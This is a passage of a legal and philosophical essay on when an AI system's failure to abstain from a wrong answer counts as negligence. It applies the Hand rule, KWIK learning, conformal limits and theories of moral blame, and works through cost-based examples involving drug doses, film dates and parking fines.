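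The two rules can also apply to different decisions. Chow's rule determines whether a system should answer a single input. A developer usually sets a threshold in advance for thousands of inputs, and Hand considered a similar standing arrangement, in which someone would stay aboard the barge during working hours.

Suppose each right answer provides $10 of value and each wrong one does $90 of harm. If a stricter threshold would withhold 1,000 more answers, 80 of them wrong, it would lose $9,200 of value to prevent $7,200 of harm, so the developer can reasonably keep the current threshold. But suppose 100 of those answers concern children, and 40 of the 100 are wrong. Withholding only those 100 would lose $600 of value and prevent $3,600 of harm, so it was unreasonable not to make an exception for children. The outcome of a lawsuit may therefore depend on which precaution the injured person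 says was missing.

Whether an error is negligent may also depend on what other people did. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives the example of a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 accident, an expected loss of $100. The injurer can remove the risk for $60, and the victim can halve it for $40. If neither does anything, both are negligent. But if the victim has already spent $40, the injurer would have to spend $60 to prevent a remaining expected loss of $50, so a court that takes the victim's precaution as given would not find the injurer negligent.

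But the lowest total cost in this example is $60, when only the injurer acts. A court that assumed everyone else behaved efficiently would ignore the victim's precaution and find the injurer negligent. A developer whose customers check every answer is in a similar position. Whether it should have made its system abstain more often depends partly on whether a court takes into account checks that the customers should not have needed to make.

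### KWIK learning as strict liability and as a rule of conduct

KWIK learning resembles strict liability because a single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, however careful the learner was. But unlike strict liability, KWIK also limits when the learner may answer, much as a speed limit restricts how fast someone may drive. With yes/no labels and no noise, the learner may answer only if all the hypotheses still consistent with the data agree on the label.

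Rane distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on excessive speed in bad weather. The KWIK requirement is a rule in this sense because it applies equally to a film date and a drug dose. A learner that guesses correctly still breaks it, just as a driver can break the speed limit without hitting anyone. Strict liability would not apply in either case because nobody was harmed.

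The comparison with strict liability also fails when a company can choose to pay for its errors. Suppose a company earns V for each right answer, pays H for each wrong one, and earns nothing when it abstains. It profits from answering whenever the probability of error, p, is below V/(V + H). If every injured person makes a claim and the company receives the full value of its right answers, strict liability gives it a reason to follow Chow's rule. The company would still give many answers that KWIK learning forbids.

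Ordinary negligence can contain a strict element too. A review on the legal website Jotwell discusses the *Dashiell* case, in which a driver hit a mule standing in front of his car in good visibility. A fact-finder might infer that he was not paying enough attention. But on another reading, which the review attributes to the scholar Cornell, failing to see the mule was negligent in itself, even if the driver had been as vigilant as required. A court that applied this reading to AI might treat a missed warning as a breach even if the developer had tested the system properly.

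### Conformal limits and incident rates

Conformal abstention more closely resembles Diamantis's proposal to compare an algorithm's injury rate with the combined rate for people and machines. Both measure a system's performance over many cases, so neither shows whether a particular answer was reasonable.

But Diamantis bases his limit on how well others do the same task, while in conformal abstention the designer chooses it. He argues that his limit would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. Under conformal abstention, a system certified to be wrong at most 5 percent of the time could replace staff who are wrong 1 percent of the time, and make people less safe.

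Another difference is that a conformal limit usually counts every wrong answer equally, while an injury rate leaves out the harmless ones. A system could stay within its 5 percent limit while its errors became more harmful, for example because people began to use it for medical questions.

### Can people be to blame for a risk they did not notice?

Hart's workman did not think about the people in the street. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be morally to blame for a risk they never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out an argument against blame that Michael Zimmerman originated and Gideon Rosen developed.

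Suppose John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John did not know what the button did, so he is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. Perhaps he had thrown away the instruction booklet without reading it. But by the same reasoning, he is to blame for that only if he knew it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. He is therefore to blame for Mary's injury only if his ignorance traces back to something he did while aware that it was wrong. Few careless acts begin this way, so most careless people would not be to blame.

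King (2009), in *The Problem with Negligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two drivers. Sven chooses to get drunk, drives home and hits a family's car. Nate backs out of his driveway while thinking about his meetings and half listening to the radio, and hits a child. Sven's crash traces back to his decision to keep drinking, but Nate never decided to be inattentive. King finds it hard to tell negligence like Nate's from inadvertence, which is normally an excuse, and concludes that Nate is not morally responsible for the injury.

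Clarke disagrees. He imagines promising his wife that he will buy milk on the way home, then thinking about a paper he is writing and driving past the shop. He had no reason to set a reminder, because he almost always remembers such plans, and nothing unusual distracted him. He thinks he is still to blame, because forgetting fell below a standard suited to his own abilities and situation. People who could not have been expected to notice a risk still have an excuse, so his view isn't a moral version of strict liability.

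William FitzPatrick gives another reason to blame people who didn't know better. He argues that they are responsible for ignorance that results from faults such as overconfidence, laziness or a lack of curiosity, even if they do not recognize these as faults.

Critics doubt that an unused ability is enough for blame. Neil Levy argues that people do not control whether they remember something at the right moment, so remembering depends partly on chance and can't reasonably be expected of them. Greenberg, in *What does it say about me*, raises the objection that Hart does not explain why failing to use an ability reflects badly on a person in the way that blame requires. These objections are stronger against moral blame than against compensation, because a court can decide that Nate should pay for the child's treatment without deciding that he is a bad person.

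### The model and the people responsible for it

In the exchange that led to *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT first refused to open a link, then invented its contents when given the link again. It had just shown that it could abstain, so the second reply fell below its own earlier standard, much as Clarke's forgetting did. But Clarke's condition for blame applies only to morally responsible agents, who need ordinary adult abilities to deliberate, make decisions and respond to moral reasons.

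A warning signal in a language model shows that its developer may have been able to take a precaution, but it does not show that the model has those abilities. The internal signals about false premises that Wagner found are also evidence about the developer, if the developer could have discovered and used them.

Developers are often more like Sven than Nate. They know that their systems will make errors, and they choose how readily the systems answer, so an error can be traced to a conscious decision. A developer who skips a test on children's X-rays, and so never learns of the errors, is more like John throwing away the booklet. On Zimmerman's view, that developer is to blame only if they knew that skipping the test, or some earlier failure that led to it, was wrong. On Clarke's view, it may be enough that someone with their abilities should have known that skipping it was wrong. The law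 is stricter than both views because, as in the haystack case, it does not lower its standard for a developer who is unusually bad at recognizing risks.

The person who uses the system can be negligent too. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers remain responsible for invented cases in their briefs because AI has no legal agency, and that the inventions are foreseeable. In the paper's simplified model of a language model, the output first repeats some facts of the case, then gives six pieces of correct legal analysis, and then switches to an invented case. A lawyer who checked only the beginning would miss the error.

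However, the calculation uses a single attention head, one small component of a language model, and represents legal content with four short lists of numbers that the researchers assigned. The calculation shows that such a switch is possible in a simple system, but not that the switch is why real models invent cases. The paper also mentions better evidence that lawyers could have foreseen the risk. Since 2024, several American bar authorities have told lawyers to learn about the limitations of generative AI before using it for clients.

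Proving that a developer could have foreseen an error may be harder. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that AI agents may cause harm by acting in ways that are hard to predict. Rane answers this kind of objection with *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949). A company had a man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have predicted the rat, but the court held the company liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline in that room.

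On this reasoning, a developer need not have foreseen the exact falsehood a chatbot would invent. But if it is enough to foresee that models sometimes make things up, then every invented answer was foreseeable, and the foreseeability test excludes none of them. The injured person still has to identify a precaution that was worth taking.

### A test with four questions

Four questions cover the points on which these arguments turn:

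1. Was there a warning that the answer might be wrong, or could the developer or operator feasibly have supplied one?
2. Was abstention available, or could the designer reasonably have made it available?
3. What would abstaining have cost?
4. How grave was the possible harm?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the failure to abstain was not negligent, though someone may have been careless in another way. If both answers are yes, the answers to the third and fourth questions determine the limit on the chance of error, V/(V + H).

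A developer might reply to the first question that its competitors do not give such a warning either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a rule from the *Bolam* case that would help this defence. Under that rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. The tugboat owners without radios lost a similar argument in the United States, so the same omission might be negligent in one country but not in another.

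Suppose three systems sample ten answers to each question and measure how many agree with the answer they are about to give. All three then answer wrongly:

| | Drug dose | Film date | Parking fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers that agreed | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of similar answers that are wrong (p) | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Gain from a right answer, compared with abstaining (V) | $20 | $0.10 | $15 |
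| Harm from a wrong answer, compared with abstaining (H) | $20,000 | $0.20 | $135 |
| Highest acceptable chance of error | 0.1% | 33% | 10% |
| Negligent? | Yes | No | Yes |

A nurse asks a hospital's assistant for a child's dose of a sedative, and it gives the most common of its ten answers. The low agreement among those answers was a warning, and abstaining would have meant only a ten-minute wait for a pharmacist to supply the right dose. Even if the figure for harm were a hundred times too high, the limit on the acceptable chance of error would be only about 9 percent, far below the actual 40 percent. If the assistant had not measured agreement, the developer would have to explain why it omitted such a simple check.

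The answer changes if the child is in danger and there is no pharmacist until morning. Suppose the right dose is now $30,000 better than no treatment, and a wrong one $20,000 worse. The acceptable chance of error rises to 60 percent, so giving the dose is reasonable, preferably with a clear statement of the doubt.

A chatbot tells a curious user that a 1975 film came out in 1974. There was a warning, so the error was avoidable in the strong sense. But it was not negligent, because little depended on the answer and abstaining on all such questions would have withheld 70 right answers for every 30 wrong ones.

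Suppose instead that a distributor says it needs the date to find out whether the film's copyright has expired. A wrong answer could cost $50,000, so the chatbot should abstain. If the distributor had asked only for the date, the developer could reasonably have set the threshold for ordinary users.

**The error within a certified allowance.** A city's chatbot gives a driver the wrong deadline for contesting a parking fine. The driver misses the real deadline and pays an extra $135. The city can show that it properly calibrated the chatbot to answer at most 5 percent of all questions wrong. But its records show that answers with eight matches are wrong 25 percent of the time, and a clerk could have answered the question at a cost of $15 in staff time and waiting.

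The certificate does not justify this answer, because the chance of error was above the 10 percent limit. If all ten sampled answers had agreed, and only 2.5 percent of such answers were wrong, the same mistake would have been reasonable.

### Defensive silence

A developer that keeps each chance of error below the correct limit is not negligent, so it gains nothing in court by making its system abstain more. This answers the objection that developers would protect themselves through excessive abstention. The test accounts for needless abstentions through V, and Hand made the same allowance for the barge's attendant when he wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", because the man has to go ashore sometimes.

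However, this reply holds only if a developer can predict where a court will set the limit. If the limit could be between 5 and 10 percent, a cautious developer will choose 5. People who receive a harmful answer also have a more obvious reason to sue than people who never receive a useful one. Courts could reduce this imbalance by treating some harmful abstentions as negligent too.

### Hindsight

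Another objection is that a warning looks clearer after something has gone wrong. Suppose a flag appeared on 1,000 answers, and 990 of them were right. An investigator who looks only at one of the ten wrong answers may think that the developer ignored an obvious danger, although only 1 percent of the flagged answers were wrong.

An investigator who searches for a warning after an error will usually find one. If 100 independent signals each flag 5 percent of all answers, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one flagged any given answer, right or wrong.

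Rane quotes the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case about police force, that courts should not judge an officer's conduct "with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Applied to abstention, this means an investigator should consider only signals that the developer used, or that a careful developer would have used, before the error. The investigator should then count how often answers with the same signal were wrong, including answers that nobody complained about. This is possible only if the developer or operator kept records of those answers. If they kept none, a court could reasonably be less willing to accept their claim that there was no warning.

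An investigator has to decide which answers count as similar, because the records don't determine this. The answer about the sedative could be grouped with all answers about doses, which are wrong 3 percent of the time. It could also be grouped with answers to questions about children's doses on which only four of ten sampled answers agreed, and those are wrong 40 percent of the time. The narrower group is usually more informative, but an investigator who keeps narrowing it will eventually be left with only the wrong answer. A fairer choice is the narrowest group that a careful developer would have examined before the error and that contains enough answers to give a reliable error rate.
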